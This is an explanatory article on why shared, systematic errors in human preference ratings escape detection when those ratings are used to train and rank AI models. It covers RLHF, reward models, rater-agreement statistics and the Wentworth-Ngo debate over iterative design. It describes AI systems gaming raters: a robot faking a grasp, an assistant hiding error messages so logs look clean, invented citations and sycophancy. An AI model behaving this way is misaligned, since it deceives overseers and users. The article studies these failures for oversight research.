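# Detecting systematic errors in human preference ratings used to evaluate AI

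## Human preference as a yardstick, and the doubt about it

A human preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two or more AI answers is better, or of how good a single answer is. The rater may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user who clicks a vote button. Developers of language models rely on these ratings because many requests to a chatbot, such as "help me write to my landlord", have no single correct answer. Most people can still tell, or believe they can, which of two drafts they would rather send.

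Human preference ratings sometimes fail to track a model's quality. If raters tend to misjudge in the same direction, a model can earn better ratings without improving, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not reveal the error.

### From votes to a score

In a pairwise rating the rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. This is easier than giving marks out of ten, since one person's seven may be another's five. But a vote yields only a win and a loss, so the developer needs some way of turning thousands of them into a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a number, its strength, and ties the strengths to the chance of winning:

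P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between them. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger side about 73%. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A won 75 of 100 votes against B and there are no other data, A's estimated lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Because all the strengths lie on one line, the model can also use votes on A against B and on B against C to predict A against C, even if nobody compared those two.

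The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie, and the names appear after the vote. Arena estimates each model's strength by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and reports the results on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Hiding the names removes one obvious bias, brand loyalty. Voters also know what they wanted from the prompt, though they may not know whether an answer is true.

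In the formula, "strength" means a tendency to win votes. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so whether strength also means quality depends on the voters.

### Ratings as a training signal

Developers also use ratings to train models. They can't have people rate every answer a model writes during training, so they train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. Developers fit it using the Bradley-Terry formula again, this time with individual answers instead of models. For each pair that a rater has judged, training adjusts the network to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. After enough pairs, the network can score answers that no person has read.

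Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score as the reward. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the language model as it was before RLHF, because the reward model's scores become less reliable as answers differ more from those it was trained on.

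A developer who trains on ratings and then evaluates by ratings therefore relies on the same kind of judgement at both ends.

### What people want, what raters approve, what the reward model predicts

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether standing desks reduce back pain, and wants the studies. In one answer, the chatbot describes the evidence as thin and names two real studies. In the other, it firmly says yes and lists six studies with authors, journals and page numbers, but four of them do not exist. The student wants a fair account with sources she can find in a library, so the first answer is better by her own standard.

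Now 100 raters compare the two answers. None of them looks up a citation, which would take longer than the rest of the task, and 70 prefer the confident answer because it seems more thorough. A reward model trained on judgements like these predicts that 68% of raters will choose it. The prediction differs from the raters' actual choices by two percentage points. The gap between the raters' choices and what the student wants is far worse, because most raters prefer the answer the student wants less.

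A careful developer would naturally test the reward model against fresh ratings. A thousand new raters, who show as little interest in citations as the first hundred, split about 70 to 30. The reward model predicts this split with very little error, so it passes. The test is sound, but it measures only how well the reward model predicts raters, not how well raters judge answers, because it uses their ratings as the standard.

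Fresh ratings do catch the reward model's failures of prediction, which can be serious. If training against the reward model led the chatbot to answer every question with forty citations and no argument, the reward model might score those answers highly, but people would immediately reject them. Fresh ratings would not catch the wrong order of the two desk answers, because people don't notice that it is wrong.

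An early experiment at OpenAI showed that raters can approve of behavior that doesn't achieve the goal. In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot that was meant to learn to grasp a ball from people's comparisons of short video clips. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked to the raters like grasping. The researchers could notice this because they had a second way of knowing where the hand was, and they added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

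How far approval can differ from what people want depends on the question. A joke or a birthday verse succeeds mostly by pleasing the reader, but a medical dose or a citation is right or wrong whether or not anyone likes it. Many requests involve both taste and fact, and a single vote does not separate them.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Collecting more ratings from the same raters reduces the effect of random error but not of systematic error. Random error varies from one judgement to the next, as when a rater misclicks or skims a pair. Some of these slips favour the more confident answer and some the more modest one, so they cancel out as ratings accumulate. Systematic error pushes ratings in the same direction each time, so a rater who always favours bullet points will still favour them after a thousand pairs.

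A larger and more varied pool of raters dilutes a habit that only one of them has. A larger pool does not help with shared error, which is systematic error common to most of the raters in use. Failing to check citations is a shared error because the task gives raters little time and no pay for looking things up, which affects nearly everyone who does it.

### The doubt in 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading pessimist about advanced AI for two decades, described the problem in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Human raters, he wrote, make systematic errors that can be briefly described and predicted, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns a distorted account of what people want. He also claimed that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards they gave would kill them.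 He argued for the premise about raters without offering measurements, but it does not depend on that conclusion, and anyone can test it on today's chatbots.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, published the same year (2022), made the doubt more general. Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), began with a truism of engineering: people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. This feedback loop works well in most fields, and he reasoned that where it works for AI, humanity probably survives. He concluded that anyone who wants to lower the risk should focus mainly on cases where the loop fails. He counted the hiding of problems among the most basic failures: "If we can't see the problem, we can't iterate on it." He judged RLHF uniquely bad in this respect because it trains a system to look good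 to its overseers.

In one of his examples, a future language model supplies a working design for a fusion reactor that somebody might be able to turn into a bomb, and the user may never think to ask about bombs. A commenter pointed out that asking would not be enough, because if the model said the design was safe, the user would still have to judge its reasons. Wentworth agreed that being unable to check the reply was enough to cause failure by itself. The stakes are higher than in the standing-desk example, but the problem is the same: the person who approves the answer cannot assess the part that matters.

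The sharpest objection in the comments apparently came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose earlier dispute with Wentworth had helped prompt the essay. He called the argument structurally invalid because it rested on a false dichotomy between a design loop that works and one that fails. In his view, RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them. If iterative design can succeed to varying degrees and survival depends on reaching some threshold, RLHF might carry developers over it, a possibility the argument excludes by allowing only two outcomes.

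Wentworth replied that companies already do the easy part. Customers complain, engineers log faults, and companies train the faults away, whether or not any safety researcher works on RLHF. Research on the method would then matter only if commercial iteration fell just short and a little more of it would be enough. He thought the chance of this was negligible, and he put the chance that iteration fails to align a system of human-level generality close to 1. His critic answered that Wentworth was no longer describing two likely outcomes, since he now gave failure nearly all the probability, and that it would be better to ask how much iteration helps than whether it works.

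Neither man offered data on the probabilities, and ratings of today's chatbots could hardly settle that question. They disagreed less about ratings than their tone suggests. Both accepted that human feedback can remove faults that people notice, but they disagreed about how much of the danger lies in faults that people do not notice, and whether research can make those visible. Another commenter remarked that researchers can sometimes recast a problem to make it easier to iterate on. Wentworth agreed and called this one of the main lines of attack.

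The objection is useful in practice because it suggests that a feedback loop can work for some faults and be broken for others. The same company may have a good loop for grammar, which any rater can judge, and a broken one for citations. A loop is broken for a fault if the fault matters and persists or grows because the evaluation does not detect it. This need not cause a catastrophe, and researchers can test for one fault at a time.

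*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a post on Beren Millidge's website, draws a different lesson from Wentworth's premise. It argues that people have a poor record of getting things right by reasoning alone. Errors creep into any long argument that isn't tested by experiment, so it is better to expand the range of situations in which iteration works. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to a challenge from Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar settings and iterate carefully towards one that accepts it everywhere. It argues that attempting this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but does not consider it proven impossible.

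### "The iterative design loop hasn't failed yet"

The question became more precise in the comments under Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a satirical dialogue between Simplicia, who finds present-day language models reassuring, and Doomimir, whose arguments follow Yudkowsky's. Doomimir argues that people who press a thumbs-up button will make mistakes, and that training will favour a system that models the button-pressing over one that adopts the values behind it. Simplicia grants that this sounds plausible "as philosophy" but cites an experimental result showing that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should do more than lower performance a little.

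Her own statement of the result contains at least a good part of the answer. The network still performs well as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Scattered errors meet that condition even when there are very many of them. A shared error can violate it, as with the standing-desk answers, where the most common verdict is wrong. The digit experiment is good evidence that random error does little harm, but it leaves open how much harm shared error does.

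As the two characters went on arguing in the comments, Simplicia stressed that a language model gets most of its abilities from training on internet text, with RLHF as a small adjustment afterwards, whereas the robot that faked its grasp had learned from rewards alone. She expected some sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) and conceded that a civilisation that handed all its thinking to such systems might eventually die of problems they had not mentioned. But she pointed out that GPT-4 could describe the strategy of threatening or bribing its raters and did not use it. She was hopeful because researchers could run experiments at all. "The iterative design loop hasn't failed yet," she said, adding that this could not last forever.

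Wentworth almost certainly wrote the reply, which is in Doomimir's voice. Its writer called it "somewhat more Wentworth-flavored" than the earlier instalments, and a later reviewer of the dialogue named Wentworth as the commenter who had continued Doomimir's side. He first addressed the absence of bribes. In a Boy Scout exercise, he had once watched people try to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Only two succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth himself tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. Threats and empty promises failed. By analogy, a model that exploits its raters' weaknesses will do so in ways they do not recognise, so the absence of open threats is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

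He then turned to the claim about the loop, using the military strategist John Boyd's scheme, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. He argued that failures typically occur in the first two steps, when people do not see the problem or look in the wrong direction, and so never begin to correct it. To the people inside it, a loop that has failed in this way feels like one that is working. He therefore asked Simplicia, if the loop were already importantly broken, "what empirical result would tell you that"?

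He offered some hypothetical examples of what such failures might look like in a language model:

- Raters and developers believe a falsehood that specialists know to be false. The model has read the specialists' papers, but it earns approval for repeating the error.
- The specialists believe the falsehood too. The model may have enough information to detect the pattern, and training still rewards the accepted view.
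- Nobody has time to check citations, detailed citations look good, and the model learns to invent them.
- One of several recommended options involves slightly more forced labour or animal suffering. The user would care, but even experts struggle to trace the effect, so ratings ignore it.
- An option works well at first and does terrible damage over decades, as leaded petrol did. Raters score the advice immediately after reading it.
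- An activity sounds enjoyable, or its sellers say that it is, and most people who try it do not enjoy it much.

Wentworth presented these as possibilities, without evidence that any of them has happened. He also anticipated the suspicion that it is convenient to allege failures nobody can see. He answered that training against ratings removes the faults raters see and leaves the rest. This is a reasonable explanation of why such faults would be hard to find, and he did not use it to excuse a lack of testing. He wrote that an experiment must judge its results by something better than the labels used in training. He therefore dismissed a summarisation study that Simplicia had cited, because its final judges were again human raters. He praised OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model plays the fallible rater and people have better answers to check the results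 against.

That requirement is much easier to meet for some items on his list than for others. Anyone who checks can catch an invented citation, and a librarian can do it in minutes. Catching falsehoods that specialists recognise means paying for a specialist in every field that users ask about. Somebody has to go back and ask people whether they enjoyed what the model recommended. Supply chains and slow poisons are harder to check, because although a researcher can trace some of the effects or wait for them, the model under test may be obsolete before the results arrive. If the specialists themselves believe a falsehood, there is currently no better judge to consult.

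## Theory: why more ratings do not expose an error that raters share

A few lines of algebra show why votes alone cannot reveal a shared error. Give every answer a true quality, u, which measures how well it serves the person who asked. Give it also a shared error, b, the amount by which raters in general overrate it. An answer that raters tend to underrate has a negative b. A rater cannot perceive u and b separately, and responds to how good the answer seems, which is their sum:

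s = u + b

The sum s replaces strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' sums. The formula already accounts for random error, because the answer that seems better can still lose some votes.

The likelihood of a set of votes is the probability that the model gives to exactly that record of wins and losses. It is a product with one factor per vote, and each factor depends only on s. Adding some amount d to an answer's quality u and subtracting it from the answer's error b leaves their sum s unchanged, so the likelihood is unchanged too. The values (u + d, b − d) therefore fit the votes exactly as well as (u, b) for every d, and d can differ from one answer to the next. Statisticians call u non-identifiable because even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data could not determine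 it.

### Two worlds that produce the same votes

Suppose that one of these two descriptions is true:

| World | Answer | True quality u | Shared error b | Apparent quality s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mistaken | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raters mistaken | B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Raters correct | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raters correct | B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

B can appear 0.5 points better than A either because it is 0.5 points better or because it is 1 point worse and the raters overrate it by 1.5 points. In both cases, B wins about 62% of votes.

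With 100 votes, the standard error of B's winning share (roughly, how far a sample's share typically lies from the real one) is just under 5 percentage points. A developer who observes 62% can be 95% confident that the real share is between 53% and 72%. With 10,000 votes, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the interval narrows to between 61% and 63%. The extra votes give the developer a more precise estimate of how often raters prefer B, but they don't help determine whether B is better.

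Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under them. Here each vote is equally likely whether the raters are right or mistaken, so the ratio is 1, and a developer who starts at even odds is still at even odds after ten thousand votes. By contrast, if an expert with time to check both answers picks the better one nine times in ten, a single verdict from her in favour of A moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 that the raters are mistaken.

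### Behaviour does not settle what people want

Anyone who tries to infer people's wants from their actions faces a more extreme form of the same difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hypothetical observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The paper divides the person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. The observer has to recover both parts from the behaviour alone.

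Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is very simple, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce the observed behaviour.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out a planner like that, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and found that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and always gets it. In a third, the person wants to avoid whatever they do and picks the worst option every time. An explanation that most people would accept has to include a long list of particular biases and their sizes, so the two researchers argued, without claiming a proof, that it is longer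 than any of these.

Simplicity also fails to fix the direction of a person's wants. Take the ordinary explanation that a rater likes accurate answers and is fairly good at recognising them. Reverse the sign of both parts and the result is a rater who dislikes accuracy and is correspondingly bad at avoiding it. This takes about as much program to write, and it predicts the same votes. (The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could rig a language so that their favourite explanation had the shortest program.)

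Nobody believes that raters dislike accuracy, but this confidence does not come from observing their votes. Armstrong and Mindermann called such beliefs normative assumptions, and thought that people must share many of them because they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. The formula s = u + b already assumes that raters reward quality when nothing misleads them. This rules out raters who prefer lower quality, but the ratings still fit both worlds in the table equally well. The theorem is therefore broader than chatbot ratings require, but it shows that no amount of observed behaviour can supply the missing information, which has to come from another source.

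### Raters who see only part of what happened

The algebra allows b to have any cause. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied in detail the case where raters see only part of what the system did. They started from an earlier result about raters who see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough comparisons, those raters' choices reveal the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which course is best.

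Lang and colleagues then considered a rater who sees only an incomplete record, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by the value expected under that belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores the belief and treats the judgement as if it were based on what really happened. They proved that even with infinitely many comparisons, ordinary RLHF rewards the behaviour that looks best to the rater. In the earlier notation, u is the real value of what the system did, s is the value the rater expects after reading the record, and b is the difference.

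The main example is a software assistant that has to install two packages, with a rater who reads only the log. For the second package, the assistant can install normally, skip the installation, or install with a command that discards error messages. If the log has no entry for the second package, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. A visible error looks worse to the rater than no entry, unless the rater is suspicious enough of missing entries. Below that level of suspicion, RLHF teaches the assistant to discard error messages. In a simulation, the learned behaviour changed at the calculated level.

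The paper calls this deceptive inflation. A system shows it relative to another when raters overestimate its performance by more on average and it also looks better to them overall. The definition does not require intent. A related fault, overjustification, occurs when a system performs worse than another but raters underestimate it less. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with her supervisor proving that she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

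Suppose RLHF settles on a system that is not truly the best, and that the same events always produce the same record. By the theorem, the chosen system must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best system that RLHF would reject. The chosen system looks better than the truly best one but performs worse, so the gap between its appearance and its performance must be higher. This can happen only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. More overestimation in a system that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a system that performs worse is overjustification.

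The theorem describes only the end point of unlimited training, so it does not show how close any current chatbot is to that point. It also assumes that a rater's choices follow the formula, which the researchers considered optimistic because real people make further mistakes.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could undo the error by working out what the rater believed. They used four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four. A version that took the beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding command, so the rater's votes cannot show how much the rater minds the command.

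Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed the repair further. They argued that nobody forms a belief about every step of a long process, so they described beliefs in terms of features, the general properties a person cares about. If the developer knows that raters thought the robot hand was grasping the ball when it only seemed to be, the raters' approval is evidence that they like grasping, and the developer can reward actual grasping instead of the illusion.

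Suppose that the raters in the standing-desk example also vote on some answers whose citations are obviously fake. The developer can learn from those votes how much raters dislike fakes, then mark down the answer whose fakes went unnoticed. Lang and Forré proved that this kind of correction fully recovers people's values if the raters' beliefs, taken over everything they see, cover all the combinations of features that can really occur. But the developer must know what the raters believed and which features each answer truly has. For the desk answer, the developer must know that four of the six studies do not exist, which the raters missed. Lang and Forré made the preliminary suggestion, which they did not test, that large AI models might supply an adequate stand-in for the raters' beliefs.

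### Estimating error without an answer key

One well-established method seems to contradict this argument, because it estimates how often raters are wrong without any record of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several observers may note the same fact differently and nobody knows the truth. The method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict on each question. It then measures how often each observer departs from that guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

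A small case shows where the information comes from. Three equally good raters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and any two of them agree on 82% of the questions. Let a be the chance that a rater is right, the same whether the true answer is yes or no. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are unrelated,

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82

The solutions are a = 0.9 and a = 0.1, so the agreement alone is consistent with raters who are right 90% of the time and with raters who are wrong 90% of the time. Choosing between them requires the assumption that raters do better than chance. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists that assumption among the usual requirements of the method.

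The other requirement is that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that knowing one rater got it wrong does not change the probability that another did. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the model's key assumption and describes the model as "a simplified version of reality", though a very useful one.

The method fails when raters share an error. Suppose that 30% of the questions contain a trap that draws every rater towards the same wrong answer, while the rest draw them towards the right one. Traps are equally common among questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. On every question, each rater independently has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer to the one they are drawn towards. Two raters still agree on 82% of the questions, and the method still estimates that each is 90% accurate. Their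 true accuracy is 66%, because they are right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the traps. Adding raters does not help, because the votes follow the same pattern as votes from raters who are 90% accurate and err independently. The method recovers the answer that raters are drawn towards, but cannot detect that this answer is sometimes wrong.

Two studies of AI judges give an idea of how much shared error can cost. AI judges are language models that rate answers in place of people, so the numbers do not carry over to human raters, but the arithmetic does. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r between pairs, then they contain about as much independent evidence as

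k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

judges with unrelated errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5, and their errors stayed correlated across different families of model and styles of prompt. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at the first panel's correlation an infinite number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. Both studies could measure the correlation only because they had reference answers to compare the judges with.

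Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because many diseases have no perfect test to check other tests against. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independent errors biases the estimated accuracy of the tests, but still does much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. This favours Dawid and Skene's approach over taking the majority vote as correct. Some models drop the independence assumption, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the analyst has to know which tests have related errors, ideally from knowing how the tests work.

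Recent work on AI judges takes the same approach. *CARE* (2026) models judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, one of which is true quality and the rest shared influences. The method then has to identify which factor is quality. *JABER* (2026) is more cautious. When judges agree, it allows both that they may be right and that they may share a bias. This is the correct response to the two worlds in the table, and choosing between them requires other evidence.

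### Which errors a labelling study can find

The most systematic account of what repeated ratings can separate comes from survey research. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treated a label as a measurement and split a rater's tendency to give the correct label into four terms:

Y* = μ(item) + β(item) + ρ(rater) + σ(rater, item, occasion)

Here μ stands for the item's true label and β for error caused by something in the item itself, such as ambiguous wording. The term ρ is a rater's lasting tendency, and σ is the effect of circumstances such as tiredness.

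Asking the same people the same question twice isolates σ, since nothing else has changed. Giving the same items to many raters isolates the differences in ρ, so a harsh or careless rater stands out. Comparing raters cannot isolate a tendency they all share to the same degree, or separate μ from β, because both belong to the item. Moving any amount from one to the other leaves the probability of every label unchanged, as with u and b.

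Researchers need some way to decide which labels are correct, and Chew and colleagues used consensus. They studied 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the annotators had judged whether the pooled labels and explanations made sense. The researchers treated the label with the most approval as true and counted departures from it as errors. By this measure, items for which annotators had accepted more than one label had about nine times the odds of error. But if all four annotators shared a mistake, the analysis would treat it as the truth and count a dissenting label as an error.

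The researchers' decomposition assumes that the terms are separable. They acknowledged that two annotators might agree because both rely on the same shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences.

### What the argument does not cover

The argument applies to errors that raters share, not to random error or one person's habits, and it holds only while votes are the only evidence. Even with the same votes, a developer can reach very different conclusions depending on what she assumes about b. Suppose she expects gaps in quality and gaps in shared error to be about the same size, and describes each by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If unlimited votes put B ahead by 0.5, there is still a 36% chance that A is the better answer. If she expects the error gaps to be a quarter as large, the chance is about 3%. For questions that people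 are known to judge well, 3% may be the right figure, and distrusting every vote would be a mistake.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) considers scores from people whose bias has an unknown, nonzero average. Such scores can't reveal the true values exactly, but they can still identify the best option if the expected score always rises with true quality. Graders who take two marks off everything meet this condition. The raters of the standing-desk answers violate it, since they gave the worse answer the higher rating. Whether a given set of ratings meets the condition is usually the point in dispute. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what people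 want. It also identifies mild conditions under which the error stays in proportion to the mistake in the model, and its conclusion is optimistic.

With enough structure, a pattern in the ratings can prove that raters err. *Averaging Bias* (2026) shows this for ratings of whether a text is faithful to its source. A text is faithful only if every sentence is, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. Given a scorer that is accurate enough on single sentences, an unbiased rater's verdicts must correlate more closely with the lowest sentence score than with the average. If the verdicts correlate at least as closely with the average, the rater is letting good sentences compensate for a bad one. The proof needs an agreed definition of a faithful text and a source of information about individual sentences, and neither comes from the ratings.

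Comparing two groups of raters helps under similar conditions. If one group is free of the error, the apparent qualities estimated from the two groups' ratings differ by b. If both groups have some of the error, the difference shows only how much more of it one group has. A comparison of novices with experts can therefore miss errors that the experts also make.

### Can raters be wrong about taste?

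One objection is that for many requests, no true quality exists apart from what people prefer. If a birthday verse is good because its readers like it, then u and s are the same thing, b is zero by definition, and the algebra adds nothing. This is right for pure matters of taste, where a researcher who claims that people like the wrong jokes is only expressing her own preference.

The objection applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. A vote depends on both what a person wants and which answer they believe provides it, and that belief can be false. The student who asked about standing desks wants studies that exist. She might well have voted for the confident answer, but she would change her vote if she learned that she could not find four of the papers. Likewise, people know best whether they want a persuasive letter to a landlord, but the landlord's reply can show that they chose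 the less persuasive draft.

Economists use the principle of revealed preference to infer what people want from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann accepted it as an approximation, but objected that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. They cited an experiment in which irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. Few of those people would agree that their tastes included the digits, although one could interpret their choices that way.

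Raters also reject some of their own judgements. In the sentence-pair data, annotators sometimes decided two months later that their own earlier label and explanation made no sense. Chew and colleagues fitted a model that estimates this rate at around 7% for a typical annotator, though the figure is rough because there were only four annotators. Interpreting sentences is hardly a question of taste. A change of mind shows that a recorded vote can differ from what the same person endorses on reflection, though it does not show which judgement was right.

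Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled preference, because people make up an opinion when asked. Their argument weakens the objection, since it is odd to call a vote infallible if the rater had no opinion before being asked. It also limits the case against raters, because a vote cannot misreport a settled preference that the rater does not have.

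Claiming that ratings are systematically wrong therefore requires a standard that the raters or users themselves accept, such as a fact they care about, whether a program runs, or their own view of advice after they have followed it. Without such a standard, the objection still holds.

### What counts as a broken loop

It is easy to show that raters make mistakes and much harder to show that a developer's feedback loop has failed because of them. Proof that it has failed requires three findings about the same fault:

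- Raters err in one direction on something that matters, by a standard independent of their ratings.
- The error persists or grows as developers optimise their models.
- The developers' own measures do not register it.

If raters overlook invented citations but newer models invent fewer of them, something is correcting the fault, and the raters' oversight has done little damage. Theory gives some reason to expect a worse result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised model with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited comparisons. Training makes this model more sycophantic if raters, on balance, favour answers that endorse the user's view over answers that are true, and less sycophantic if they favour the true ones. The paper conjectures that the effect is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Arena, because that person may hold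 the misconception that an accurate answer would correct. Real training has limited data and stops early, so experiments are needed to show whether the error grows in practice.

Developers can also find errors without ratings. A company whose raters never open a citation may run a program that looks up every one, and if its engineers act on the results, its feedback loop works for citations. The last finding is the hardest for outsiders to establish because companies publish only some of what they measure. A public leaderboard's failure to detect a fault is evidence about the leaderboard, but it is little evidence about a company that also checks for the fault privately.

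## Checks that use only the ratings: agreement, consistency, drift and style

Checks that use only the ratings are popular because they don't require anyone to find out which answers were really better. They can reveal many problems, and a bad result usually means something is wrong with the ratings. But ratings can pass every check while most raters make the same mistake, because votes alone cannot separate quality from an error that raters share.

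### Agreement and the number of raters

The simplest check is to give several people the same answers and count how often they agree. The raw percentage looks better than it is, since two people who toss coins over pairs of answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who toss coins have an expected κ of 0, and raters who always agree have a κ of 1. The raters described earlier agreed with each other on 82% of yes-or-no questions, although 30% of the questions contained a trap. If half the true answers are yes, they would agree on 50% by chance, so their κ is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.64. Researchers commonly call that substantial agreement, even though these raters were right only 66% of the time.

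Low agreement is more informative. It can mean that the raters are careless, that the instructions are vague or that neither answer is clearly better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 paid participants judge pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of ratings. The participants chose the same answer as the original rater 56.1% of the time. At that rate, one recorded label is a weak predictor of what the next person would choose.

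The usual remedy is to average over more people, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the benefit. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of the same size. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, uses the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity scores correlated at 0.39, but averages over eight people have a reliability of 0.84.

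As k grows, the panel's reliability approaches 1 for any positive ρ, regardless of why the raters agree. For the raters who fall into traps, ρ is 0.64, and a panel of ten has a reliability of about 0.95. Their majority verdict becomes more accurate as the panel grows, but its accuracy can never exceed 70%, because the majority is wrong on every trap question.

Researchers disagree about how many ratings each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This study compared only one rating per document with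 two, so the findings may not conflict directly.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that raters carry their habits from item to item. Accounting for those habits raised the best number of raters per item on one measure from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings. This advice is useful for dealing with random error and personal habits, but all three studies count an evaluation as successful if a repeat would give the same result. An evaluation can meet that standard even if its raters consistently overlook invented citations.

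### The same rater twice

Consistency checks compare each rater's ratings with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to argue that many ratings express no settled preference. In one of them, PRISM, some people had rated the same prompt and answer more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. In about one case in six, a person's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart.

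Two of those pairs show how this kind of comparison can separate random from systematic error. One pair was about how to find weaknesses in software. More than a fifth of raters gave its two wordings scores over 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences largely cancelled out. The other pair was about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls. About a quarter of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages still differed by about 15 points, at 79.6 and 64.7.

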